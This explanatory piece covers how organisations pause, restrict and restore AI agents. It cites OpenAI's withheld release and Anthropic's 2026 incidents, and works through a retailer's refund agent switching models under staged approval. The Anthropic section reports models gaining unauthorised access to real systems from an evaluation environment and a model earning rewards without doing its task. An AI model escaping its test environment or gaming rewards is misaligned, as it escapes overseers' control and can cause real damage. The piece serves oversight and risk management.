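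On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions better documents and stronger results on professional work, but gives no results for the behaviour that had stopped the release of 6.1. Customers therefore have to test for that behaviour to know whether the problem is solved.

Withholding a version before release is the least disruptive way to step back, because no user depends on it yet. The retailer can do the same with a new model as long as the old one is available.

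### What Anthropic paused and what it brought back

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems without permission. The models were running in an outside company's test environment, which should have been closed off from the internet but was not. They had no cybersecurity safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, explains what the company stopped and the conditions under which each part resumed.

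| What Anthropic paused | What changed | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity tests | Real-time blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, review of past runs | Running again |
| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests | Rules on isolation, written limits for each task and live monitoring | Running again under those rules |
| Higher-risk training environments | A similar automatic check, adapted for training | Most running; some waiting for a manual review or an improved check |

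Anthropic reopened some things after the first repairs and kept the rest closed. This is a sensible way to shorten a pause, provided someone keeps a list of what is still closed.

Some of the causes predated the incidents. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of a model's training after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments as faulty and returned each to use only after it was repaired and recertified. But some faulty environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

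Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, with strict conditions for each team's return to its old job. The company admits that this effort largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the July incidents came from. Its pre-release tests had not revealed the behaviour either, and it has since added tests for it, including a task that the model can't solve within the rules.

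The retailer could easily make the same mistake. If its evaluation set runs with credentials for the live payment system, the agent can pay out real money during a test while the team believes it can't act without approval. When the retailer suspends the agent's authority, it has to do so in tests as well.

In October, after resuming and after a review had found further incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, says the restriction will last until the company is confident that it can control and track what the agents do. This condition is weak because it includes no test, so nobody outside the company can tell when Anthropic has met it.

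### The refund agent gets a new model

The retailer has 30 days before its old model becomes unavailable. It first runs the new model on the evaluation set and on last month's refunds. For the refunds, staff read only the cases where the two models disagree. The new model passes, so the team moves customers to it in the usual steps.

When the model changes, only refunds under 50 dollars have to go back a stage. The agent's record of choosing the right order and the right refund came from the old model, so every small refund the new model proposes needs approval. Refunds of 50 dollars or more and replies in the agent's own words already need approval. The agent can keep looking up orders because the database, not the model, controls which orders it may open. The payment caps don't depend on the model either, so a quick test of each control is enough.

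The agent can return to the stage it left after 2,000 checked small refunds without a serious error, the same number of clean proposals as in its first period. The plan below assumes 350 small refunds a day and two minutes for each.

| Period | Customers on the new model | Small refunds to approve | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 5% | 123 | 4 hours |
| Second week | 20% | 490 | 16 hours |
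| Third week | 50% | 1,225 | 41 hours |
| Day 22 | 100% | 350 | 12 hours |

Until day 22, the old model keeps paying small refunds to the remaining customers without approval. If the provider had replaced the model without notice, staff would immediately have had to approve all 350 refunds a day, which would have taken nearly twelve hours of work a day for about six days. The retailer therefore needs people who still know how to approve refunds, even in months when they rarely do it. Otherwise, customers will have to wait for their money when the agent goes back a stage.

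On day 16, after about 900 clean refunds, a man uses an email address he shares with his wife to report a lost parcel. She has also lost a parcel, and the new model opens her order and proposes a refund to her card. The approver notices the name and refuses the refund. The proposal still counts as a serious error, so the condition has failed.

The team adds a rule to the payment system that sends any claim to staff if two accounts share the email address. It also turns the case into an evaluation task and searches earlier traces for similar cases. Because the rule is ordinary code that the team can test, the retailer allows a new count, but keeps the error in its report. It keeps the new model limited to half the customers. At 175 small refunds a day, the next 2,000 take a little over eleven days, so the agent gets its authority back around day 27, just before the old model goes. If there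 had been less time left, the retailer would have been right to move everyone to the new model and keep the approvals.

Moving an agent back a stage and moving it forward again need different rules. Anyone on call can put small refunds back under approval without asking permission, just as they can use the off switch. Only the agent's owner can let it issue those refunds without approval again, and only once the agent has met the written condition.

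### What it costs to step back too often

A team that went through all this after every change would gain little from delegation. If the retailer edited the agent's instructions once a week and each edit led to six days of approvals, the agent would work alone only one day a week.

By the earlier estimates, the retailer gains 88 cents less from a small refund when staff approve it than when nobody checks it, so going back to approval for 2,000 refunds costs about 1,760 dollars. Suppose a bad version would lose 10,000 dollars before the weekly sample review exposed it, and approval would prevent the whole loss. The full step back is then worthwhile only if the chance of a bad version is above about 18%. A change in the wording of an apology is far less likely than that to produce a bad version.

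Checking 200 refunds instead costs 176 dollars, and would pay for itself if the chance of a problem were about 2%, provided the sample revealed it. With 200 refunds, the team has an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one refund in 100, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. A short check therefore suits small changes that could cause common, inexpensive mistakes. The calculation leaves out the cost of serious errors, so the team still needs to check the full sample when a change, such as a new model, could cause one.

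Frequent pauses also change how people behave. Support staff who depend on the agent will be tempted to grade a serious error as minor if every entry in the incident log suspends it. Engineers will put off repairs or stay on an old model for too long if every repair brings a week of approvals. Approvers who see long runs of good refunds after harmless changes may be less careful when a version really is worse.

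False alarms do similar damage. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. The reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct warnings show what can happen when people stop believing an alarm, although Anthropic doesn't say that too many false alarms were the reason.

The retailer decides to release ordinary changes once a month. Engineers still test each change separately on the evaluation set, and the whole release then goes through one live check of 200 refunds. New models, new tools and anything that affects who gets paid go through the full procedure. Urgent repairs don't wait for the monthly release, but each gets its own live check.

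The team also records what it finds each time the agent goes back a stage. If ten checks in a row after wording changes reveal no problems, the team has reason to make those checks smaller, but ten is too few to justify dropping them. If a check after a supposedly harmless change reveals a refund to the wrong person, the retailer has put that kind of change in the wrong group and should move it.
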